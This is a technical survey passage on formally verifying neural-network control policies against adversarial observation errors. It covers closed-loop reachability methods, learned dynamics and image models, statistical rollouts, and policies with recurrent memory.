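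Robust control theory had long analysed feedback loops whose parts are known only within limits, whereas most verifiers for neural networks dealt with single decisions such as classifying an image. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) combined the two approaches. Its method searches for an invariant set, a single set of states that the system never leaves, instead of computing a new set for each step. The resulting guarantee therefore has no time limit.

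The algorithm starts by guessing a limit on the observations. A verifier then proves a bound on the network's actions for all observations within that limit. A linear model of the system gives the largest observations that actions within this bound and the permitted errors could ever produce. If these stay within the guessed limit, the limit holds forever, because no step can be the first to break it. Otherwise, the algorithm raises the guess and tries again.

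A pole on a cart falls over without control, so bounded actions alone do not keep its observations bounded. For such systems, Wang, Weng and Daniel split the policy into a linear part that stabilizes the model and a remainder, and bound only the remainder. This also keeps the link between state and action. The steering robot's policy is entirely linear, so its remainder is zero, and the method gives the correct limit of 0.05 metres for a robot that starts on its path.

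The method was tested on a small network that balances a pole, with errors only in the measured angle. An older method, which describes the network by its Lipschitz constant, could certify errors of up to 0.014 degrees. With the pole allowed to lean by up to 0.7 degrees, the new method certified errors 5.3 times as large, or about 0.07 degrees, which still requires a very accurate sensor. The main result also used a linearized model with no allowance for model error, although the theorem permits such an allowance.

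### Searching every action an attacker could cause

When an agent has only a few actions to choose from, a proof can follow individual states instead of sets of states. Wu and colleagues use this approach in an algorithm called TASC. They define safety on the true positions of the cars in their driving simulations. In their policy, one network estimates the positions of nearby vehicles from an image, and a second chooses an action from those estimates.

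At each state, a verifier bounds the position estimates for all images within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. It then finds every action the second network could choose for any of those estimates. TASC simulates each action from the true state and repeats the calculation at each resulting state. If no branch reaches an unsafe state within the horizon, the policy is safe from that starting state against every permitted attack. The search resembles the one in *CROP*, but it checks for unsafe states instead of adding up rewards.

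Each branch contains exact states, so no box grows along the way. The difficulty is the number of branches. To find the largest safe $\varepsilon$, TASC tries a list of values in increasing order and re-examines a state only if the larger error makes new actions possible there. It explored less than 5 percent of the full tree of actions with a horizon of 5 steps, less than 0.01 percent with 10 steps, and less than 0.001 percent with 15. Few searches reached the limit of 500 states.

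These shares are small partly because policies trained with proved bounds allow few actions at each state. But TASC stops as soon as it finds an unsafe state, so the search can also be short for a fragile policy. Policies trained without such bounds, including those with ordinary adversarial training, received no meaningful certificates.

The proof covers one known starting state in a deterministic environment. TASC needs a simulator that can take any action from any state and render the image the car would then see, but it does not need equations for the dynamics. If the real camera would produce different images, the verifier has checked the wrong ones.

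### The least sensor noise that causes a failure

A related search ranks each branch by its noise, which is the largest error the branch needs at any step. At each state, a verifier uses binary search over the radius to find the smallest error that could cause each action. The search always extends the branch with the lowest noise and stops when it reaches an unsafe state.

Suppose two sequences of errors can make a robot hit an obstacle. One has errors of 2 and then 9 centimetres, and the other has errors of 5 and then 6. The search starts with the 2-centimetre branch and finds that continuing it would take an error of 9. It then switches to the 5-centimetre branch and reaches the collision with an error of 6. Every remaining branch needs an error of at least 6 centimetres, so smaller errors cannot cause a collision within the horizon.

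The search thus produces an attack and a proof that no weaker attack works, whereas an attack experiment alone produces only the attack. Even an unfinished search proves a lower bound on the noise an attack needs, because any attack not yet found needs at least as much noise as the lowest remaining branch. If the search had stopped after the first branch, it would have proved that errors below 5 centimetres are harmless.

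An incomplete verifier may report a smaller error than an action needs. The proof is still valid, but the attack may not exist. Like TASC, the method needs a list of discrete actions, a horizon short enough to keep the tree manageable, and a simulator that behaves like the real system. Each search covers one starting state, so a finite number of searches cannot cover a continuous region.

### Training for a longer verified horizon

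Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train a policy so that a verifier can verify it from a region of starting states for as many steps as possible. Because both the policy and the dynamics are neural networks, the verifier can treat several steps of the closed loop as one deep network, which keeps the links between states and actions across those steps.

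VSRL begins with a short horizon and lengthens it during training. It records starting states that led to a violation or near-violation of a safety rule at any earlier stage. Bounding a long horizon in one piece would exceed a GPU's memory, so VSRL divides the horizon into phases and passes a box of states from one phase to the next. If one policy cannot cover all the starting states, VSRL trains additional policies for the remaining parts of the region and chooses one policy at the start of each episode.

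The researchers compared VSRL with five methods for safe reinforcement learning. The table shows the number of steps for which a verifier could prove safety from every starting state in the region.

| Task | VSRL | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 |
| Car avoiding moving obstacles | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 |
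| Drone in three dimensions | 15 | 4 |

The other methods did not train their policies for verification, and their low numbers have two causes. In the car task, their policies were actually unsafe from some starting states, with 5.8 to 12.2 percent of sampled starts leading to a violation within 50 steps. For the drone with moving obstacles, one policy was safe for 50 steps from 99.6 percent of sampled starts, but the verifier could not prove 50-step safety for any part of the region. Much of VSRL's advantage in the drone task comes from networks that give tighter bounds.

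Verifiability clearly reduced reward in lane following, where VSRL averaged 214, compared with 383 for the best alternative. In the other tasks, VSRL earned about as much as the other methods.

A drone proven safe for 15 steps may already be on course for a collision when those steps end. An invariant set would rule this out, and Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker. They ran VSRL's policies for 500 steps from 10 million sampled starts and found no violations, but these tests do not extend the proof.

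The proofs also assume that the policy reads the state correctly. An error in the first reading could select a policy that the verifier had checked only for a different part of the starting region, which could change more than one action.

### Branch and bound over the whole loop

When the dynamics are equations instead of a neural network, the verifier has to bound terms such as speed multiplied by the cosine of the heading. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this with an algorithm called CLIPPER, which encloses each nonlinear term between two flat surfaces so that ordinary methods for bounding networks can handle the policy and the dynamics together.

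CLIPPER first bounds the possible states at each step with an axis-aligned box. This keeps the link between state and action within a step but discards links between coordinates and between steps. If a box touches the unsafe region, CLIPPER can instead bound the later state with linear functions of the starting state and all the disturbances so far, which keeps those links. It can also split the possible states at some step, or the input range of one unit in the network, and bound each part separately.

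Splitting works better when it is also allowed at later steps. In two tests with 96 parts each, this gave a final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the starting region.

The researchers tested CLIPPER and other tools on 12 benchmark problems in which a system must reach a goal and avoid unsafe states. Four of the safety claims appear to be false, judging by sampled trajectories, so for these the researchers only computed the reachable sets. CLIPPER certified six of the eight remaining problems and computed the sets for the other four, which makes 10 solved. The next best tool, CORA, solved eight of the 12. CLIPPER handled an aircraft with 12 state variables over 20 steps in 14.6 seconds, but failed on a drone with 12 variables over 50 steps and on a spacecraft docking problem. CORA was faster on three problems in which the vehicle's heading turns, probably because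 CLIPPER uses upright boxes, which grow when the vehicle turns.

The benchmarks describe motion in continuous time, but the researchers converted it to steps, so the proofs apply to the stepwise version. A drone flying at 5 metres per second with a step of 0.1 seconds moves half a metre between checks, so it could pass through a thin obstacle without being inside it at any check.

### How a model error grows

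All of these proofs are conditional on a description of the environment.

| Method | Claim | Observation errors | Description of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant set (2019) | State stays within limits forever | Bounded at every step | Linear model, with an optional bounded error |
| TASC | No unsafe state for up to 15 steps, from one start | Norm ball around each image | Deterministic simulator, including its images |
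| Least-noise search | No unsafe state below a certain noise, from one start | Norm ball around each observation | Deterministic simulator |
| VSRL | No unsafe state for 15 to 80 steps, from a region | None | Neural network fitted to the dynamics |
| CLIPPER | Goal reached and no unsafe state in 20 to 50 steps, from a region | None | Equations with bounded disturbances |

An engineer can add observation errors to the last two methods by treating each error as an extra input with known limits, at the cost of larger sets. Model errors need a similar allowance. Suppose the true next state may differ from the model's prediction by up to $\eta$. The engineer then has to widen the set by $\eta$ on each side at every step. For the steering robot, this gives

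$$w_{t+1}=0.9\,w_t+0.01+2\eta.$$

With a model error of one centimetre, the width settles at 0.30 metres instead of 0.10, because the robot's corrections keep it from growing further. In a closed loop that amplifies differences by 5 percent per step, the same model error alone would add 4.2 metres to the width after 50 steps. If the calculation also ignores how the action depends on the state, the steering robot's width reaches 58 metres instead of 35.

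CLIPPER's disturbance set can include an allowance for error in the dynamics model, and the Lyapunov-barrier certificates of Wang, Wu and Singh include one in their margin $\delta$. VSRL's proofs have no such allowance, so they hold exactly for the fitted network but only approximately for the system it represents.

### Errors bounded everywhere and errors measured on samples

The widened sets prove safety only if the limit $\eta$ holds at every state and action in them. Sometimes physics provides such a limit. For example, if a car's mass lies between 1,400 and 1,600 kilograms and the brakes supply a known force, the deceleration lies in a known range at every speed. An engineer may need the limit only within a certain region, if the computed sets stay inside it.

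A learned model usually comes with errors measured on recorded transitions. Suppose the largest error in 999 randomly drawn transitions is one centimetre. The chance that another transition, drawn in the same way, has a larger error is at most one in 1,000. But a reachability proof needs an error bound that holds for every transition in the set, including rare ones that the recording missed. An attacker can also steer the robot towards the states where those rare transitions occur.

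Measurements at sampled points can bound the model error everywhere if the engineer knows how quickly the error can change. If the error has Lipschitz constant $L$ and every state-action pair lies within a distance $r$ of a tested pair, the error is nowhere larger than the largest measured error plus $Lr$. With ten test values per coordinate, a system with one state variable and one action variable needs 100 tests, while a drone with 12 state variables and four motor commands would need $10^{16}$.

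Wang, Weng and Daniel also tried their method on a model learned from data. They fitted a linear model to 30-step runs with random actions, refitted it to 100 resampled versions of the data, and used the largest deviation of each coefficient as the limit on model error. With 100 runs, the certified errors came very close to those for the true linearized model. However, refitting mainly measures how much the coefficients depend on the data sample, and it can miss nonlinear effects. These effects are very small for a pole leaning less than one degree, but they may be larger for a drone in a steep turn.

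### Learning the model and certifying against it

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) includes a measured model error in the certificate. Its method, CAROL, learns a dynamics model and a policy at the same time. From a sampled starting state, it follows a box of states through the learned model. At every step it widens the box by the observation error to bound the action, then computes the next box and widens it by the model error $\varepsilon_E$. Adding up the lowest possible reward at each step gives a lower bound on the episode's total reward, and training penalizes the policy if this bound is far below its normal reward.

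If the environment is also random, CAROL averages over the random draws but takes the worst case over the attacker. In a two-step example, the state starts at 1, the policy's action equals its observation, and the next state is the sum of the state, the action and a random term with mean zero. The reward at each step is the state plus the action. Without errors, the expected total is 6. If each observation can be off by up to 0.5, the first action can fall to 0.5, the expected next state to 1.5 and the expected second action to 1, so the bound is $1+0.5+1.5+1=4$.

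The bound on the real system is lower than the one that CAROL computes with its model. If the model's error stays within $\varepsilon_E$ with probability at least $1-\delta_E$ at each step, the theorem subtracts a term for the limited number of samples and a further penalty of

$$\bigl(1-(1-\delta_E)^T\bigr)\,C,$$

where $C$ is a constant. The experiments used a $\delta_E$ of 0.1. The penalty is then 65 percent of $C$ after 10 steps and 99.5 percent after 50. The certified rewards that Yang and colleagues report are the values before this subtraction, so they are not yet guarantees for the real environment. Keeping the penalty to 1 percent of $C$ over 10 steps would require a $\delta_E$ of about 0.001, and with it a larger $\varepsilon_E$ or a more accurate model.

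The theorem also assumes that $\delta_E$ holds at every state and action. Recorded transitions can only support it for states like the recorded ones.

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated bodies that walk, hop or run. They trained the policies with observation errors of 0.05 or 0.075 but computed the certificates for an error of only 1/255, about 0.004, because the boxes grow quickly. For the four-legged Ant, CAROL gave no good bound once the horizon reached 10 steps, and for HalfCheetah the limit was 20 steps. Full episodes of these tasks normally last up to 1,000 steps.

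One comparison method in these experiments was SA-PPO, Zhang and colleagues' training method for continuous actions, which limits how far a false observation can move each action. Under attack, SA-PPO scored about as well as CAROL on Hopper (3,214 against 3,201) and Ant (5,327 against 5,362), and better on Walker2d. Yet CAROL's certified rewards were consistently higher when the researchers checked all the policies against the same set of separately learned models. Limiting action changes at each step did not give SA-PPO good bounds over several steps. Its policies were not necessarily fragile, because the bounds may have been loose.

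CAROL's certificates concern reward, but an engineer could also check its boxes for unsafe states, because they contain every state that an attacker could cause in the learned model for the sampled starts and random draws. This check would cover only those starts and draws.

### A learned model in place of the camera

When a policy takes camera images as input, the proof must also account for which images can occur at each state, and no equation describes that for a real street. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) trains a small network to generate the image from the state and a few numbers that represent conditions such as lighting. A range for each number defines a set of images, and the verifier bounds the policy's output over the whole set. The conditions may change independently at every step, so the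 proof also covers flickering light, even though the network was trained on episodes with constant light.

Their main test is a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. It starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second, and the controller acts 20 times per second for up to 238 steps. The researchers divide the starting states into 10,000 cells. They first search each cell for a crash, then try to prove that the cells where they found none are safe. They follow each cell's states forwards, and they also work backwards from the crash to find all the states that could lead to it. If a cell's forward set at some intermediate step contains none of these states, the cell is safe.

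| Image model | Verifier | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, grey images | Previous best | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Earlier model, grey images | New procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New model, colour images | New procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The grey-image proofs took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. The colour-image run had used 550 hours, and all but three of the undecided cells had not yet been analysed.

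Most of the crashes probably have little to do with misread images. About 35 percent of the starting states lie in cells with a crash. Under the benchmark's equations, full braking slows the car at 7.93 m/s², so from about 32 percent of the starting states the car cannot stop in time even if it brakes fully from the first moment.

Bounding several steps together, which keeps the links between them, decided only three cells with grey images, while the backward analysis decided 3,774. Keeping those links is therefore not always the most effective way to tighten a proof. The researchers do not know why the joint bounds helped so little.

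The guarantee holds for the car with the image model, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal result connects this model to the camera. The model reproduces unseen images better than earlier ones, but its root-mean-square error on colour images is still equivalent to at least 15 of 255 grey levels per pixel, compared with the single grey level in Zhang and colleagues' certificates. The test images also came from a driving simulator, and the policy for colour images estimated distance with a simpler network than the one in the original benchmark.

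The pixel error matters only if it changes the estimated distance. Suppose an engineer could show that the estimate for every real image is within half a metre of the estimate for some image the model can generate under the permitted conditions. Widening the range of estimated distances in the proof by half a metre in each direction would then extend the guarantee to the real camera. An engineer can estimate such a limit from held-out images but cannot prove that it holds for every image, for the same reasons as with learned dynamics.

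### Verification from rollouts

Statistical verification avoids the equations. An engineer runs the closed loop many times, either in a simulator or on the real system, and records how close each run comes to an unsafe state. Suppose the robot never came closer than 12 centimetres to an obstacle in 999 independent runs. Before any runs take place, each of 1,000 runs is equally likely to come closest, so the chance that the 1,000th run comes closer than the first 999 is at most one in 1,000.

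This argument requires no assumption about the dynamics, and it applies to policies of any size and episodes of any length. If the runs come from the real robot instead of a simulator, there is no model error either.

Earlier runs are a guide to the next one only if it comes from the same distribution, and an attacker changes that distribution. In the pole-balancing experiment, Wang, Weng and Daniel simulated a million steps with random errors of up to 0.07 degrees, and the pole never leaned by more than 0.073 degrees. They then used the linear model to compute errors of the same size, timed to match the loop's natural oscillation, and the lean reached 0.44 degrees, six times the random maximum. More random runs would hardly have helped, because the harmful sequence requires thousands of errors to have the right signs.

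Rollouts that include a trained attacker give a bound that holds only for that attacker. Reachability analysis covers every permitted sequence of errors, but it relies on the accuracy of a dynamics model.

Rollouts can also test the dynamics model. If a recorded run of the real robot leaves the computed sets while its observation errors stay within $\varepsilon$, the assumed limit on the model error is wrong. A thousand runs that stay inside the sets do not prove that the limit is correct, because the sets may be wide enough to contain those runs despite a model error that matters only in states they never reached.

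## Policies with memory

The closed-loop proofs above assume that each action depends only on the current observation. A recurrent policy's actions also depend on memory carried from step to step, so the induction for unchanged actions fails unless the certificates cover how earlier false readings changed that memory.

### How errors build up in memory

Suppose a policy updates its memory $h$ with each observation $o$ by the rule

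$$h(t+1)=0.95\,h(t)+o(t).$$

If every observation is wrong by the same amount $\varepsilon$, the memory is off by $\varepsilon$ after one step and by $1.95\,\varepsilon$ after two. After $n$ steps the shift is

$$\varepsilon\,(1+0.95+\dots+0.95^{n-1})=20\,\varepsilon\,(1-0.95^n).$$

The shift approaches $20\,\varepsilon$ and reaches about half that after 14 steps. Once the errors stop, it takes about 14 more steps to halve.

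A verifier that fixes the memory at its recorded value and varies only the current observation misses this. Suppose a robot uses $h/20$, a running average of its readings, to track an obstacle's sideways position, and turns when the average exceeds 15 centimetres. The obstacle stays at 10 centimetres, the average has settled at that value, and $\varepsilon$ is 10 centimetres. One false reading moves the average by at most half a centimetre, so the verifier certifies every step of the recording. But if every reading is 10 centimetres too high, the average passes 15 at the fourteenth false reading and the robot turns. The certificates are all true, but they assume the recorded memory, which the false readings have changed.

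An error that alternates between +10 and −10 centimetres largely cancels out, as it did for the steering robot, and would eventually move the average by less than 0.3 centimetres in either direction.

To repair the induction, the verifier has to check every memory within $20\,\varepsilon$ of the recorded one, together with every observation in the norm ball. The memory's shift never exceeds $20\,\varepsilon$, because $0.95\cdot20\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon=20\,\varepsilon$. If the action stays the same over this whole range at every step, the robot passes through the recorded states and the proof needs no dynamics model. In the example, the action changes within the range at some step, so the check correctly fails.

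The range grows quickly as the memory fades more slowly. With a factor of 0.99 it is $100\,\varepsilon$, and with a factor of 1 it has no limit. An LSTM, a widely used type of recurrent network, computes this factor at every step from the observation and the memory. A false reading can therefore also change how long earlier errors last.

### Stacks of recent frames

A simpler kind of memory is a fixed stack of recent observations. The original DQN used the last four frames, and adding an LSTM later made the stack unnecessary, according to *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025).

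The policy receives the whole stack as one input. If each coordinate of each frame is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, so is each coordinate of the stack, and an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the stack covers the errors in all its frames. (If the limit is on the $\ell_2$ norm of each frame's error, the ball for four frames needs a radius of $2\,\varepsilon$.) The induction then works as it does for a policy without memory. A certificate that varied only the newest frame would have the same flaw as one that assumes a clean memory.

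Every frame, whether false or useful, drops out of the stack after four steps. Extending the stack to 20 frames of 84 by 84 pixels would give the verifier 141,120 uncertain inputs.

### Why designers want memory

*Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (Fan and Obst, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm that defends a goal in air hockey. In the main comparison, the arm loses track of the puck for up to 20 steps (400 milliseconds). The researchers constructed pairs of shots that produce the same observation when tracking stops but require different saves. A policy without memory must respond to both shots in the same way, so it misses at least one.

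Their DreamerV3 agent, which has memory, clearly outperformed a memoryless policy at 400 milliseconds. Erasing its memory at the moment tracking failed sharply reduced its save rate, while erasing it when the puck was visible had no effect. One of their comparison policies used a stack of the last ten puck observations, which covers only 200 milliseconds. Halfway through the longest of these gaps, the stack therefore contains no puck position.

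Memory can also help the robot that may read "dead ahead" whether it has to turn left or right, because earlier readings may show which side the obstacle is on. But if an attacker can send that reading at every step of both episodes, the two histories are identical and memory does not help.

The theory of observation attacks gives another reason to consider memory. Zhang and colleagues use their three-state environment to prove that there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every starting state. The agent earns 1 each time it takes action 1 to stay in state 2 or 3, or action 2 to leave state 1, and the adversary may show it any state. Always choosing action 1 earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1, where even the random policy earns 50. A policy can earn something from state 1 only if some observation may lead it to choose action 2. The adversary can also show that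 observation in states 2 and 3, which lowers the return there.

Zhang and colleagues suggested policies with memory as a possible solution. But Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) proved in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* that even with memory, there may be no policy that is best from every start. They used the same environment, where the adversary can show state 1 at every step, wherever the agent starts. To earn 100 when it starts in state 2, the agent must always choose action 1 in response, which earns nothing when it starts in state 1.

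A best policy with memory exists when the numbers of states, actions and observations are finite and the probabilities of the starting states are known. Kaplowitz and colleagues present the first algorithm for approximating it, which treats the task as a game between an attacker that knows the true state and an agent that does not. Their largest tests included the Atari game Freeway, with a horizon of 12 steps.

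Long tasks are likely to remain hard. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that finding the best defence against observation attacks is at least as hard as solving a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. That problem is a special case of the defence problem, where the attacker has only one permitted observation in each state.

### Recurrent agents trained against attackers

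In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether memory helps against an attacker that shifts an agent's observed position by one cell in a small grid world. The attacker made an otherwise optimal memoryless policy run into traps repeatedly, while a controller with eight memory states earned close to the full reward. The controller was designed for this attacker, so the result does not show how it would do against a new one.

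For larger tasks, the researchers introduced ATLA, which alternates between training the agent and training an attacker. The table shows average returns under the most damaging of six types of attack. For each method, the researchers trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

| Task | Ordinary training, no memory | Ordinary training, LSTM | ATLA, no memory | ATLA, LSTM | ATLA, LSTM and penalty on action changes |
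|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

With ATLA, the LSTM agents did better in all four tasks, although the difference in HalfCheetah was small compared with the variation between episodes. Memory without ATLA helped little. In three of the tasks, adding a penalty for changes in the action helped more than adding memory had.

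The worst attack on a recurrent agent depends on the agent's memory as well as the true state. An attacker that sees only the true state may miss that attack and make the agent look more robust than it is. Researchers have also built stronger attackers since 2021.

More recent work on faults has mixed results. *MEMBOT* (2025) cites earlier evidence that LSTM policies outperform memoryless ones when sensors drop out, but notes that few studies have focused on such dropouts. In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026), recurrent policies coped with failed thrusters no better than a memoryless one, scoring between 1.9 and 4.0 percent at a high fault level, compared with 4.8 percent for the memoryless policy. Giving extra information to the network that judges actions during training raised a memoryless policy's score to 66.4 percent.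 Thruster faults change the dynamics rather than the observations, but the result shows that training does not always make good use of added memory.

### Unrolling the network over time

A verifier can treat a recurrent network that runs for $T$ steps as one deep network with $T$ observations as inputs. It computes a range that contains the memory after the first observation, uses that range to compute the range after the second, and so on. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) gives an example in which the memory starts at 0 and each step adds the observation and applies a ReLU. If the observations are 1 and 2, each with an error of up to 1, the memory lies between 0 and 2 after the first step and between 1 and 5 after the second.

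An LSTM is harder to bound because it multiplies pairs of curved functions. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVER, a verifier that encloses each product between two planes. PROVER fits each plane to sampled points, then calculates exactly how far to shift it so that it lies above or below the whole surface. It also computes several candidate planes for each product and searches for the mixture that best proves the property.

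Ryou and colleagues built PROVER for classifiers of speech, images and motion data. In one test, an LSTM read an image of a handwritten digit in slices, and every pixel could be wrong by up to 0.01. PROVER certified 91 percent of the images when the network read four slices and 63 percent when it read seven. The total pixel error was the same in both cases, so much of the drop probably comes from bounds that loosen with each step, although the two networks may also differ in robustness. Errors in the first slice were the hardest to certify because their effect passes through every later step, and a robot's episode can easily last 100 steps.

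The same approach could certify a policy along a recorded episode. At each step $t$, the verifier would have to prove that the action stays the same for every sequence of observations in the norm balls around $s_0,\dots,s_t$. The induction then holds up to the first step where this proof fails. Beyond that step, the observations to use as the verifier's inputs are no longer known.

### Extracting a finite-state controller

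Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, replace the network's continuous memory with a short list of memory nodes. They insert a small network that rounds the memory to a few numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, then run the policy and record how the rounded memory changes. The result is a finite-state controller, a table that gives the action probabilities and the next node for each node and observation.

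Adding a second node to a controller can make a large difference. In one of their examples, three states look the same to the agent. A one-node controller that always moves up reaches the goal with probability 1/3, while a two-node controller can alternate between up and down and meet the required probability of 0.9.

Combining the controller with a known, finite model of the environment gives a system in which only chance determines what happens next. A model checker then calculates the probability that the system meets a specification, such as reaching a target without hitting an obstacle. If this probability is too low, the method either adds memory nodes or trains the network further on the critical states. For the largest model, which had 160,000 states, the extracted controller had nine nodes and met its specification with probability 0.98. The whole procedure took about 2.3 hours.

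This guarantee covers memory and environment together, but it applies only to the extracted controller, so an engineer who wants it has to deploy that controller instead of the original network. The model also assumes a fixed observation for each state. An engineer could include an attacker by letting it choose any observation in $B(s)$ at each combination of state and node. The largest example has at most 1.44 million such combinations, so a computer could find the worst case by the same method as for a memoryless policy.

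### Sampling feasible memories

Marzari and Marchesini's own method, RNN-ProVe, estimates how often a policy would choose a bad action at a given state, depending on what it remembers. Most combinations of memory values never occur, so the method has to separate feasible memories from impossible ones:

1. During training, it records the memories with which the agent arrives at each state.
2. It trains a classifier on these records to recognize feasible memories.
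3. It samples random memories, keeps those the classifier accepts, and counts how many lead to the bad action.

The researchers tested agents that had to avoid obstacles on a grid and pairs of agents that had to push a box together. The table shows results from a million random samples per policy, averaged over ten policies per task, with margins of error at 99 percent confidence. For comparison, the researchers adapted an existing verifier to compute the share without sampling.

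| Task | Memory values | RNN-ProVe | Existing verifier | All random memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 by 4 | 4 | 1.42% ± 1.0 | 1.43% | 23.87% |
| Navigation, 8 by 8 | 8 | 13.37% ± 1.05 | 13.01% | 21.24% |
| Navigation, 16 by 16 | 12 | 0.79% ± 2.61 | No result in 45 minutes | 4.94% |
| Box pushing, 10 by 10 | 16 | 1.18% ± 1.76 | Not applicable | Not tested |
| Box pushing, 20 by 20 | 32 | 1.73% ± 2.12 | Not applicable | Not tested |

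Once the classifier was trained, each estimate took less than 0.05 seconds, while the existing verifier took about 3.6 minutes for the smallest grid and 17.5 minutes for the next.

In the last three tasks the margin is larger than the estimate, so the result is compatible with no violations. On the largest grid, the margin may also be too small. The theorem adds only 1.64 percentage points for the classifier's mistakes, equal to its error rate on that grid. At that rate, the classifier would misjudge about 16,400 of the million samples, a number equivalent to 13 percent of the roughly 127,000 it accepted.

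The estimate weights every feasible memory equally, so, like Corsi and colleagues' violation rate, it is not the probability that the policy takes a bad action when deployed.

The training records are a bigger limitation when an agent is under attack, because they show only which memories arise from the observations it received in training, and false readings could produce others. On the smallest grid, the policies chose a bad action for 24 percent of random memories, compared with 1.4 percent of feasible ones. An attacker that could push the memory outside the range seen in training might therefore do much more damage than the estimate suggests.

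### Bounding memory and environment together

The three methods cover different parts of the problem.

| Method | Guarantee | Memories covered | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVER | Same output for every permitted error in a fixed sequence of inputs | All that these errors can cause | Not included |
| Finite-state controller | Probability of meeting a specification | All nodes of the extracted controller | Known finite model |
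| RNN-ProVe | Estimated share of memories that lead to a bad action at one state | Those the classifier accepts | Not modelled, only sampled in training |

A safety proof for the original network under attack would have to follow the true state and the memory together:

$$h_{t+1}=g(h_t,\hat s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=f\bigl(s_t,\pi(h_{t+1})\bigr).$$

Here $g$ is the network's memory update and $\pi$ maps the new memory to an action. In principle, an engineer can apply reachability analysis by treating the pair $(s_t,h_t)$ as one larger state.

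Bounding the two parts separately gives poor results even in a simple case. Suppose the steering robot corrects by a tenth of a running average of its readings:

$$h(t+1)=0.5\,h(t)+0.5\,\bigl(x(t)+\delta(t)\bigr),\qquad x(t+1)=x(t)-0.1\,h(t+1).$$

The robot starts on its path with a memory of 0, and each reading is wrong by at most 0.05 metres. It never strays more than 0.05 metres to either side, so its true range is 0.10 metres wide. A calculation that keeps one interval for the position $x$ and another for the memory $h$ gives a range 0.90 metres wide after 100 steps, and this range keeps growing by about 0.9 centimetres per step. The separate intervals lose the link between position and memory, just as separate intervals for state and action lost the link between those two for the robot without memory.

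Keeping the link is easy with two numbers but hard with a neural network's memory. CLIPPER already failed on a drone with 12 state variables, and Fan and Obst's smaller policies would add 64 memory values to the positions and velocities of the arm and puck. Policy smoothing, which also covers policies with memory, avoids this calculation but gives only a statistical guarantee.

Fan and Obst's results suggest one way to make the calculation easier. Their policy with a purely linear memory update matched both the DreamerV3 agent and a policy with a standard nonlinear memory. Linear relaxation represents a linear update exactly, so a verifier would lose precision only in the parts of the network that read the observation and choose the action. The update also multiplies each memory value by a fixed factor below 1, as in the 0.95 example. However, it takes in the previous action, which depends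 on the memory, so this shrinkage alone does not prove that the effect of a false reading dies out.
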